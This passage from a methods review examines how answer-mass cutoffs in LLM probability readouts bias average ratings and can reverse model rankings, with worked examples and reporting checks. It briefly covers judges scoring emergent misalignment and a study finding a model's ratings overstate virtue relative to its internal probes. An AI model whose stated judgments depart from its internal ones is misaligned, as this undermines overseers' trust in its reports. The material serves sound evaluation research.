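| Ansari | 0.10 | The same, at temperature 1 | One model under one prompt type | The distribution describes a small minority of the model's behaviour | Yes | 3 of the 52 left by the lower cutoff |
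| Wu and Shi | 0.20 | Digits 1 to 6 | One rating | M shows how much of the prediction is a rating | Yes, preregistered | None in the main runs |
| Domingues and colleagues | 0.25 | Numeric scores plus a refusal label | One judged response | Too little probability on a score or a refusal | Not stated | Reported separately |
| Guo and colleagues | 0.5 | Median over a condition of the options' first-token mass | None, the cutoff only labels the condition | Below it, the model usually favours other tokens | Not stated | None |
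| Montero-Porras and colleagues | 0.90 | Answers visible among the top five tokens | One combination of game, model, suggestion and wording | The distribution is only partly observed | Not stated | No total given |

### Near-zero and rare answers

Ansari chose 0.0001 to exclude numerically meaningless ratios, but 725 of the 1,247 excluded rows (58%) came from five runs with other problems. Each run of a model produces 145 rows, one for each combination of five number ranges and 29 decoding settings. Four of the five were runs of Gemma 3 models that returned no valid probabilities on one of his two machines. The same models worked on the other machine, and he did not find out why they had failed. The fifth was the Mistral run that almost never stopped after a number.

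Other rows failed because of the decoding setting. At temperature zero, all the probability goes to the top token, so a model that opens with "Sure" has an answer mass of zero. Qwen3-0.6B is such a model, but at temperature 1 its answer mass for the range 1 to 30 is 0.211. The 10.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models fail to answer.

The 0.10 cutoff removed three conditions: the base version of Mistral-7B, and the tuned version of Gemma-2-2B with and without a prefill. Their answer mass was at most 0.027 at every range. The next lowest was Qwen3-0.6B without a prefill, at 0.112 to 0.273 depending on the range, so any cutoff between 0.027 and 0.112 would have removed the same three conditions. A cutoff of 0.20 would also have removed Qwen3-0.6B without a prefill at two of the five ranges, and a cutoff of 0.5 at all five.

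### A preregistered cutoff in use

Wu and Shi asked whether a model's charitable ratings of a whistleblower match what it represents internally. They gave Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, a story about Dr Bauer, a physician who learns that a colleague is billing for services never provided. In the four versions, Dr Bauer tells nobody, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. For each version, the model simulated 200 respondents rating 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives, such as that he wanted to harm others.

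Wu and Shi read both the expected rating and a probe for the motive at the position where the model would give its rating. They put both on a common scale using short reference texts about everyday events, with texts that state the motive defining 1 and texts that state its opposite defining 0. When Dr Bauer reported internally, the rating and the probe were close for intent to harm, at −0.02 and 0.10, and the difference could be chance. For duty, the rating was 1.18 and the probe 0.69. Wu and Shi conclude that the model's rating does not understate malice relative to the probe but does overstate virtue.

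This comparison requires the ratings to be genuine answers, so Wu and Shi ran a readout check to choose the prompt style before analysing the story. With one fixed persona, they tried a plain prompt, an instruction to give a single number, and four worked examples. For each style, the model rated a plainly true claim (that Dr Bauer is a physician) and an absurd one (that he is a fish). It also rated versions of the story that explicitly gave him a hostile or a protective motive. Wu and Shi chose the style that best separated the hostile and protective versions while keeping enough probability on the digits.

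| Result in the chosen style | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the true statement | 4.90 | 5.48 |
| Rating of the absurd statement | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Rating with a hostile motive | 2.06 | 2.84 |
| Rating with a protective motive | 1.01 | 1.81 |
| Digit mass | 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.91 |

The check is a better test than the cutoff because it shows whether the ratings respond to the content of the prompt. The base model passed both but was still of little use. In the full run, its ratings of reference texts with opposite motives differed by at most 0.50 points, while the tuned model's differed by at least 2.32. Wu and Shi called the comparison between the two models uninformative.

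The cutoff of 0.20 excluded no ratings of the original story in the main runs. In Wu and Shi's first study, it excluded 23 to 40 of the 1,260 ratings of the reference texts in each run (1.8 to 3.2%). A cutoff this low offers little protection, because in the worst case a rating on the 1-to-6 scale with an answer mass of 0.20 could be off by 4 points, out of a range of 5.

As a control, Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to protect the patients, to test whether the method detects a motive that is present. When he had reported to the authorities, the digit mass was 0 on all 600 prompts, in both the pilot and the confirmatory run. The same sentence caused no such failure when he had reported internally or to a newspaper, so the failure depended on a particular combination of sentences. Wu and Shi left the authorities condition out of the check. Its 600 prompts are 1.9% of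 the 31,200 in the design, so an overall exclusion rate would hide the loss of a whole condition.

Wu and Shi also altered the model's internal activity to see whether its ratings would change with it. They treated a setting as degraded, and did not interpret it, if more than 20% of its ratings had a digit mass below 0.20. In the main experiment, shifting the activity towards or away from a motive left the digit mass at 1.00. In the first study, shifts in random directions had reduced it to between 0.03 and 0.05. This cutoff is easier to justify than most, because the model answered normally before the intervention and the loss of digits is a sign of damage.

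### Judges with verdicts that are not numbers

In the emergent misalignment work, Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o grade a fine-tuned model's replies from 0 to 100. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes the score as an average weighted by token probability. In a comment on that post, one of the original researchers explains that the judge is instructed to answer "CODE" instead of a number if the reply is Python code unrelated to the question. Models trained on code sometimes reply this way for no apparent reason.

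Suppose the judge gives "CODE" a probability of 0.70 and the score "10" a probability of 0.30. Averaging only the numbers gives a score of 10, which looks badly misaligned, although the judge's most likely verdict was that the reply was irrelevant code. Requiring the numbers to have a total probability of at least 0.25 would not exclude this score, because their total is 0.30.

Domingues and colleagues use a different label, REF, for replies in which the model did not engage with the prompt, and count it as a valid verdict. Their scoring has three steps:

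1. Add the probability of REF to the total probability of the valid scores. If the sum is below 0.25, exclude the response from the main analysis.
2. If REF is more likely than all the scores together, record a refusal.
3. Otherwise, renormalise over the scores and take their weighted average.

This treats refusals better than a cutoff on numbers alone, which would discard a confident refusal as an unreadable response. But the scores may have much less than 0.25 of the probability. If a judge gives "20" a probability of 0.13, REF 0.12 and other words 0.75, the response passes step 1 and receives a score of 20. Domingues and colleagues count scores below 30 as misaligned, so a verdict of misalignment would be based on only 0.13 of the judge's probability.

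Following Betley and colleagues, they keep only replies with a coherence score above 50. They also check whether the ranking of models changes under 15 combinations of the coherence and misalignment cutoffs, but they do not vary the 0.25 threshold in this check.

A scoring formula can also contain an unintended mass threshold. One example is the undivided sum in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, where it also serves as the coherence score. If a judge would give a reply a coherence score of 90, the undivided sum falls to 50 or less once M is below about 0.56. A coherence cutoff of 50 would then discard the reply as incoherent only because the judge put low probability on numbers.

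### Answers missing from a short list

Montero-Porras and colleagues set their cutoff of 0.90 for coverage, the part of the answer mass that an interface shows. Seven models played two games, each as one of four group members. In one, they chose how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a shared resource that loses value as the group takes more. In the other, they chose how much, from 0 to 30, to contribute to a group total of 60, and everyone would lose most of their money if the group fell short. The prompt either suggested a number or did not. The effect of a suggested number d is its net pull:

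$$\text{net pull}(d) = P(d \mid \text{suggestion}) - P(d \mid \text{no suggestion})$$

Four sentences presented the suggestion in different ways. The table gives the average net pull:

| Wording | Shared resource | Group contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, can be changed | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled, may be kept or replaced | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
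| Suggested by the system | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The wording that gave the model the most freedom influenced its choices least in both games. Individual models changed much more between wordings. When the prompt suggested taking 26 tokens, GPT-5.4 gave that number a probability of 0.27 under the first wording and 0.88 under the second.

The interface returned only five tokens at each position, while the models could choose from 31 numbers. If a model gives each number from 10 to 19 a probability of 0.10, its answer mass is 1, but the five visible answers total only 0.50. A cutoff of 0.90 excludes this model even though it always answers. Montero-Porras and colleagues acknowledge that models may fail the cutoff if they spread their probability widely, while nearly certain ones pass easily. The cutoff therefore tends to remove undecided models, whereas a cutoff on full answer mass removes models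 that do not answer.

The threshold may also be stricter than necessary for net pull, which depends on the probability of just one number. Suppose a model gives 18 a probability of 0.60 and ten other numbers 0.04 each. The five visible answers add up to 0.76, so the reading fails, even though the probability of 18 is known exactly. Calculating other measures, such as the average number of tokens taken, requires the full distribution.

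It is hard to tell how many readings the cutoff removed, because the published tables use the same dash for low coverage and for failed requests. Under the first wording in the shared-resource game, results are missing for 4 of the 42 combinations of model and suggestion, three of them for GPT-5.4 nano. The paper also gives two different reasons for leaving out an eighth model, Qwen3-235B: the provider's interface (in the limitations section) and low coverage without a suggestion (in a figure caption).

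### Single responses and whole conditions

Guo and colleagues apply their floor of 0.5 to the median answer mass of a condition and do not discard any responses. A condition can therefore pass even when many of its responses would fail a cutoff applied to each response. If 33 of 64 responses have an answer mass of 0.99 and the other 31 have almost none, the median is 0.99 and the condition passes, but a cutoff of 0.20 on each response would remove those 31. If all 64 responses have an answer mass of 0.45, the condition falls below the floor, but every response would pass the cutoff of 0.20.

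The same threshold can also be stricter in one study than in another because the studies add up probabilities differently. Guo and colleagues add up the probabilities of the options' first tokens, which gives an upper limit on the probability of the complete options, since the model might continue a first token differently. Ansari's total is a lower limit because he counts only complete numbers in their usual spellings. For the range 1 to 5, the Mistral run that almost never stopped after a number would clear Guo and colleagues' floor, but it fails even Ansari's lowest cutoff.

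## How dropping low-mass responses changes results

A mass threshold changes the average rating when the responses it removes have a different average from those it keeps. The size of the change depends on how many responses are removed and how far apart the two averages are. It can be large enough to reverse a comparison between two models.

### The size of the shift

Let R be the expected rating of a response, and let S be 1 if the response passes the threshold and 0 if it does not. The average of the kept ratings is E[RS]/P(S=1). Since E[RS] = Cov(R,S) + E[R] × P(S=1),

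$$E[R \mid S=1] = E[R] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,S)}{P(S=1)}$$

Filtering therefore leaves the mean unchanged only if rating and survival are uncorrelated. If π is the share of responses kept, the same shift is

$$E[R \mid S=1] - E[R] = (1-\pi)\left(E[R \mid S=1] - E[R \mid S=0]\right)$$

This is the share dropped times the gap between the kept and dropped averages.

Suppose a model rates 100 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. It gives 60 tasks a rating of 4.0 with an answer mass of 0.95, 10 tasks a rating of 1.5 with a mass of 0.60, and 30 tasks a rating of 1.5 with a mass of 0.15.

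| Mass threshold | Tasks kept | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3.00 | 1.22 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 3.64 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

At a threshold of 0.2, the shift is 0.30 × (3.64 − 1.50) = 0.64. At 0.7, the filter removes every task the model dislikes. The standard deviation also falls, so the filtered result looks more precise than the unfiltered one.

Such a correlation is plausible, because a model may well comment on a task or decline to rate it when it would otherwise rate it low. Answer mass can also vary with less obvious factors, such as whether the model's answer is right, as in the tests by Guo and colleagues.

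The second formula also implies that the shift cannot exceed the share of ratings dropped times the length of the scale, so dropping 2% of ratings on a 1-to-5 scale moves the mean by at most 0.08. Collecting more data doesn't reduce the shift. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.1 with being kept, a filter that keeps 70% of responses raises the mean by about 0.065. With 10,000 tasks, this is more than five times the standard error of the filtered mean.

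Zero correlation ensures only that filtering leaves the mean unchanged. If the low-mass tasks are rated 1 and 5 in equal numbers and all the others are rated 3, the mean stays at 3, but filtering removes every strong opinion from the results.

Dropping pairs can also change a fitted utility scale. In the earlier example where the three log-odds did not add up, least squares placed the poem about 1.9 above the contract. If the poem–contract pair falls below the threshold, that gap grows to 3.0, which makes the preference look stronger. Two free utilities can always match two pairs, so the fit also becomes perfect and no longer shows the inconsistency.

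### Rankings that reverse

Suppose model X gives the same ratings as in the example, but with high answer mass on every task. Model Y has the same answer masses and ratings as in the example, except that it rates the 60 popular tasks 3.9 instead of 4.0. So X rates every task at least as high as Y does.

| Tasks averaged | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 3.00 | 2.94 |
| Those each model keeps at a threshold of 0.2 | 3.00 | 3.56 |
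| The 70 that both models keep | 3.64 | 3.56 |

Applying the threshold to each model separately puts Y ahead by more than half a point. Y gains because its average no longer includes 30 tasks that it scores low, while those tasks still lower X's average. On the 70 tasks where both models meet the threshold, X leads again.

A similar change of order appears in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), which tests language models on Bazi, a Chinese system of fortune-telling based on the time of birth. When invalid responses count as wrong, the top three models are Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, in that order. When invalid responses are dropped, Qwen3.8-Max moves from third to first. The paper does not treat the second order as a ranking because it depends on which requests the service completed. Counting failed requests as wrong answers can also bias the results, since a request may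 fail for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge.

Missing readings also affect one result in the study of suggested values by Montero-Porras and colleagues. They report that the most permissive wording ("select whatever number you prefer") weakened the influence of every suggested value in the shared-resource game. When the suggestion was 26, the seven models gave that number an average probability of 0.48 under the neutral wording. Only six models have readings under the permissive wording, and their average was 0.45. The missing model, GPT-5.4 mini, gave 26 a probability of 0.90 under the neutral wording. Without it, the neutral average is 0.41, so the suggestion had slightly more influence under the permissive wording.

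The difference is small either way, and GPT-5.4 mini's reading may be missing because a request failed rather than because of the coverage cutoff. The result for a suggestion of 18 is robust, with averages of 0.88 and 0.41 across the six models that have readings under both wordings.

### Comparisons across training and steering

Fine-tuning can change how often a model answers at the scored position, so a threshold may keep different questions before and after training. For example, one measure in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses a two-option question about whether the model knows an answer. In Tulu 3, an open model, the two option letters together had an average mass of 0.62 after supervised fine-tuning, and 5% of items were below 0.5. After further training on preferred and rejected replies, the average was 0.39 and 82% of items were below 0.5. A cutoff of 0.5 would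 therefore keep 95% of the items for the earlier version but only 18% for the later one.

Tuning can raise or lower the answer mass. In Ansari's random-number test with a range of 1 to 30, tuning raised it from 0.341 to 1.000 for gemma-3-1b and lowered it from 0.961 to 0.026 for gemma-2-2b. A threshold can therefore remove the base model from one pair and the tuned model from another.

Model size can have the same effect. Guo and colleagues used a prefill to make three Qwen3 models judge their own answers to 500 MMLU questions. The two answer labels together had at least half of the probability on 398 questions for the 4B model, 479 for the 8B model and 494 for the 14B model. Dropping responses below 0.5 would remove 20% of the smallest model's questions and 1% of the largest model's.

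How much exclusions matter depends on the model as well as their number, because a shift that is trivial for one model can be serious for another. In Wu and Shi's first study, excluding ratings of reference texts could have shifted an average on the 1-to-6 scale by at most 0.09 points for the tuned model and 0.16 for the base model, if the exclusions were spread evenly over the texts. A shift of 0.16 would be small for the tuned model, but it is about a third of the distance between the base model's averages for opposite motives in the later confirmatory run.

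In steering experiments, which change a model's internal activity, a filter can make the model's preferences appear to shift when they haven't. Suppose the model in the 100-task example starts with high mass on every task, and steering lowers the mass on 30 disliked tasks to 0.15 without changing any ratings. A threshold of 0.2 then drops those 30 tasks, which raises the average rating from 3.00 to 3.64 and makes it look as if steering made the model like the tasks more.

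Wu and Shi do not interpret a setting if more than 20% of its ratings have low mass, which gives some protection. But a setting that loses exactly 20% would still pass, and its filtered average could be off by as much as one point on their scale. This did not affect their main experiment.

### Cutoffs that favour decided models

A probability-mass threshold tends to exclude undecided models even when they always answer, so the remaining measurements make models look more decisive than they are.

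If an interface had shown only the top five tokens, a coverage cutoff of 0.90 would have excluded every base model in Ansari's data, assuming each number is a single token. Under an even spread over his range of 1 to 30, any five numbers have a total probability of 0.167, so a model whose top five numbers hold 0.90 is at a distance of at least 0.733 from an even spread. The base models in his 15 pairs had distances between 0.063 and 0.498. At most eight of the tuned models could have passed the cutoff. Ansari could not have found that tuning concentrates the distribution, because he would have had no base models left to compare.

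The cutoff also leaves some models with less data than others. Montero-Porras and colleagues average each model's response to suggestions that differ from its favourite number. In the shared-resource game with the neutral wording, most models' averages cover five such suggestions, but GPT-5.4 nano's covers only two. Its average could differ from the others because of which suggestions are missing.

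Filtering by confidence has a similar effect. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) removes cases where a model is unsure whether its own answer is right. The strictest setting drops every case with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, which leaves only 14.0% of the cases from OLMo's maths data. This setting affects Qwen less because its probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1. The paper treats the setting as a stress test because the amounts of data left for the two models are no longer comparable.

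Dropping responses makes a group of models look too decided. Filling in the missing answers avoids this selection, but generous filling tends to make each model look too undecided. Costa and colleagues note that their rule for missing digits slightly inflates the model's uncertainty. When coverage is high, filling usually causes a smaller error than dropping.

### Results reported with and without a filter

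Few studies seem to report both versions of a result, and some of the best examples filter on something other than answer mass.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compares checkpoints before and after preference training on 500 multiple-choice items per model line. The average difference was 0.093 on all items and 0.093 (95% interval 0.083 to 0.103) on items where the answer letters had at least half of the probability mass in both checkpoints. This filter dropped about 29% of the data overall, keeping 486 items for OLMo 3 and 492 for OLMo 2, but only 125 and 308 for the other two lines. The unchanged average is reassuring, but shifts in individual models could have cancelled out, and the study applied the filter to this comparison only after the fact.

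*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) also found that filtering items by probability changed little. It tested whether adding an option alters the odds between two existing ones in Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every option on a list. A preregistered filter kept the 677 items on which one of the original options had a probability of at least 0.10 in both of two baseline requests. Among these, adding a near-copy of an option typically shifted the log-odds by 0.61, and adding other options shifted them by 0.21 to 0.30. The paper reports the same pattern without the filter. Because this filter removes lopsided choices rather than non-answers, the result is only indirect evidence about mass thresholds.

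In Ansari's study, the excluded gemma-2-2b pair moved in the same direction as the others. Its distance from an even spread rose from 0.106 to 0.542 after tuning, although the tuned reading has an answer mass of only 0.026. With this pair included, the distance rises in all 16 pairs instead of all 15, and the average increase falls from 0.494 to 0.490. A stricter threshold of 0.5 would also exclude gemma-3-1b, whose base version has an answer mass of 0.341. The average increase across the remaining 14 pairs is 0.473.

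Two of Ansari's 17 pairs, gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B, are missing from the comparison, but the average distance increases even in the worst case. The distance on this range must be between 0 and 0.967, so even if nothing is known about either version of Mistral-7B or about gemma-2-2b after tuning, the average increase over all 17 pairs must be between 0.37 and 0.54. Averages over many models are fairly robust in this way, but extremes are not, since the same threshold changed which model counted as the most even.

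*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* shows how a filter can appear to improve accuracy. It combined the screening decisions of many recalibrated raters by majority vote and kept only participants on whom at least 80% of the raters agreed. This kept 71% of participants and raised the majority vote's accuracy from 78% to 86%. Single raters also improved on the retained participants, from 75% to 83%, so most of the gain came from removing difficult cases. The filter kept 82 of the 104 participants who did not screen positive on the questionnaire, but only 24 of the 45 who did. The majority vote detected 56% of the positive screens among the retained participants, compared with 58% before filtering.

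Consensus among raters is a different criterion from answer mass, but a model judge's accuracy on responses that pass a mass threshold could rise for the same reason.

### The case for filtering

Low-mass ratings can be wrong, so the unfiltered average is not always the better estimate. In the 100-task example, the 30 tasks with a mass of 0.15 have a rating of 1.5, but the model would begin its reply to them with something other than a rating 85% of the time. If its full replies to those tasks gave an average rating of 4.0, the average over all 100 tasks would be about 3.75. The filtered average of 3.64 would then be a better estimate than the unfiltered 3.00.

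Keeping the low-mass ratings means assuming that the model's real average for those 30 tasks is 1.5. Presenting the filtered mean as the result for all 100 tasks means assuming that it is 3.64, the same as for the other 70. Filtering is more accurate if the real average is above 2.57, the midpoint between the two, and less accurate if it is below, but answer mass alone can't show which is the case.

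Random errors in low-mass ratings mostly cancel out in a large average, but systematic errors do not. For example, averaging more of the low-mass forecasts that Guo and colleagues collected would not have corrected the forecasts' strong lean towards 10 out of 100. Low-mass readings can also make a real effect look smaller. If a new prompt raises ratings by 0.5 on 70 tasks and the low-mass readings for the other 30 do not change, the average increase without filtering is only 0.35.

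*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) makes a related argument for filtering before renormalising. The study samples 20 replies to a question, groups those with the same meaning and drops groups whose total probability is below 0.1. If the model spreads its probability over many replies, every group may have very little. Without the filter, renormalising would still give one of them a large share and make it look like a confident answer. The argument applies directly to preferences, but the 0.1 cutoff does not, because the study adds up the probabilities of sampled replies and a group's total can exceed 1.

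A threshold removes informative readings along with misleading ones. A cutoff of 0.5 would have discarded the chance-level forecasts, but also the ratio between "True" and "False" that ranked answers to TriviaQA questions well. Filtering is easier to justify when the low mass has a known cause unrelated to the preference. Ansari's failed Gemma runs are a clear case, because the same models worked on his other machine.

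### Ways to check and report a filtered result

The simplest check is to recalculate the result at several thresholds and with no threshold. In the example, every threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 gives a mean of 3.64. A researcher who tried only that range would conclude that the threshold makes no difference, even though applying one raises the mean by 0.64. Researchers should report the number of responses kept next to each result, separately for every model and condition. Fixing the main threshold in advance stops them from choosing the one that gives the result they prefer, but the responses kept are still a selected sample.

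Researchers should also recheck a threshold whenever the answer set changes, because new options may shift the relative probabilities of the existing ones. For Jev, adding options typically moved the log-odds between two existing options by up to 0.3, even when no new option was a near-copy of an existing one. A shift of 0.3 would change a 0.70 probability of choosing one option over the other to 0.63 or 0.76.

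In comparisons between models, averaging over the items that all of them keep removes the reversal between X and Y. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) does this in a sensitivity analysis, keeping only questions to which both systems gave a valid answer. A separate analysis uses all 1,273 questions and counts failures on the first attempt as wrong. A third removes 108 questions that may depend on a missing image for every system, so the exclusion leaves no system with an easier set of questions than the others.

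Comparing models only on the tasks they all keep leaves out tasks that one model declines to rate, which may be where the models differ most. The shared set also tends to shrink as more models are added. If each of ten models keeps 90% of tasks independently, they have only about 35% in common. Adding an eleventh can change the comparison between the first ten.

The average rating can be bounded without dropping any responses. Applying the earlier limits on the overall rating to all 100 tasks puts the average between 2.76 and 4.06, a range that includes both 4.00 and the unfiltered average of 3.00. If X has a mass of 0.95 on every task, its average is between 2.90 and 3.10. Y's is between 2.71 and 4.01, so the bounds don't show which model would give higher ratings on average in complete replies. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 30 tasks where Y has a mass of 0.15. Sampling 20 complete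 replies to each of these tasks, only 600 in total, would probably settle the question.

Weighting each rating by its answer mass looks like a compromise between keeping and dropping:

$$\bar{R}_M = \frac{\sum_i M_i R_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

In the example, the weighted mean is 3.61, nearly the same as with a threshold of 0.2. Weighting reduces the influence of low-mass responses instead of dropping them, and the resulting shift follows the same formula with M in place of S. For X and Y the weighted means are 3.00 and 3.53, so the false reversal remains. The weighted mean does avoid an arbitrary cutoff. It is the average rating expected from sampling one reply per task many times and discarding every reply that does not begin with a rating. Studies that sample text and drop invalid replies therefore have the same selection problem, even if they never calculate answer mass.

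Answer mass is also worth reporting as a result. In the example, it averages 0.95 on the tasks the model likes and 0.26 on those it dislikes. This difference might mean that the model tends to object to disliked tasks before rating them, and a filter would remove most of the evidence for that. In Tulu 3, training raised the share of items with answer mass below 0.5 from 5% to 82%, which is a change in the model whether or not its answers changed. A prefill could raise the mass and make filtering unnecessary, but showing such a change would still require measuring the mass without the prefill.
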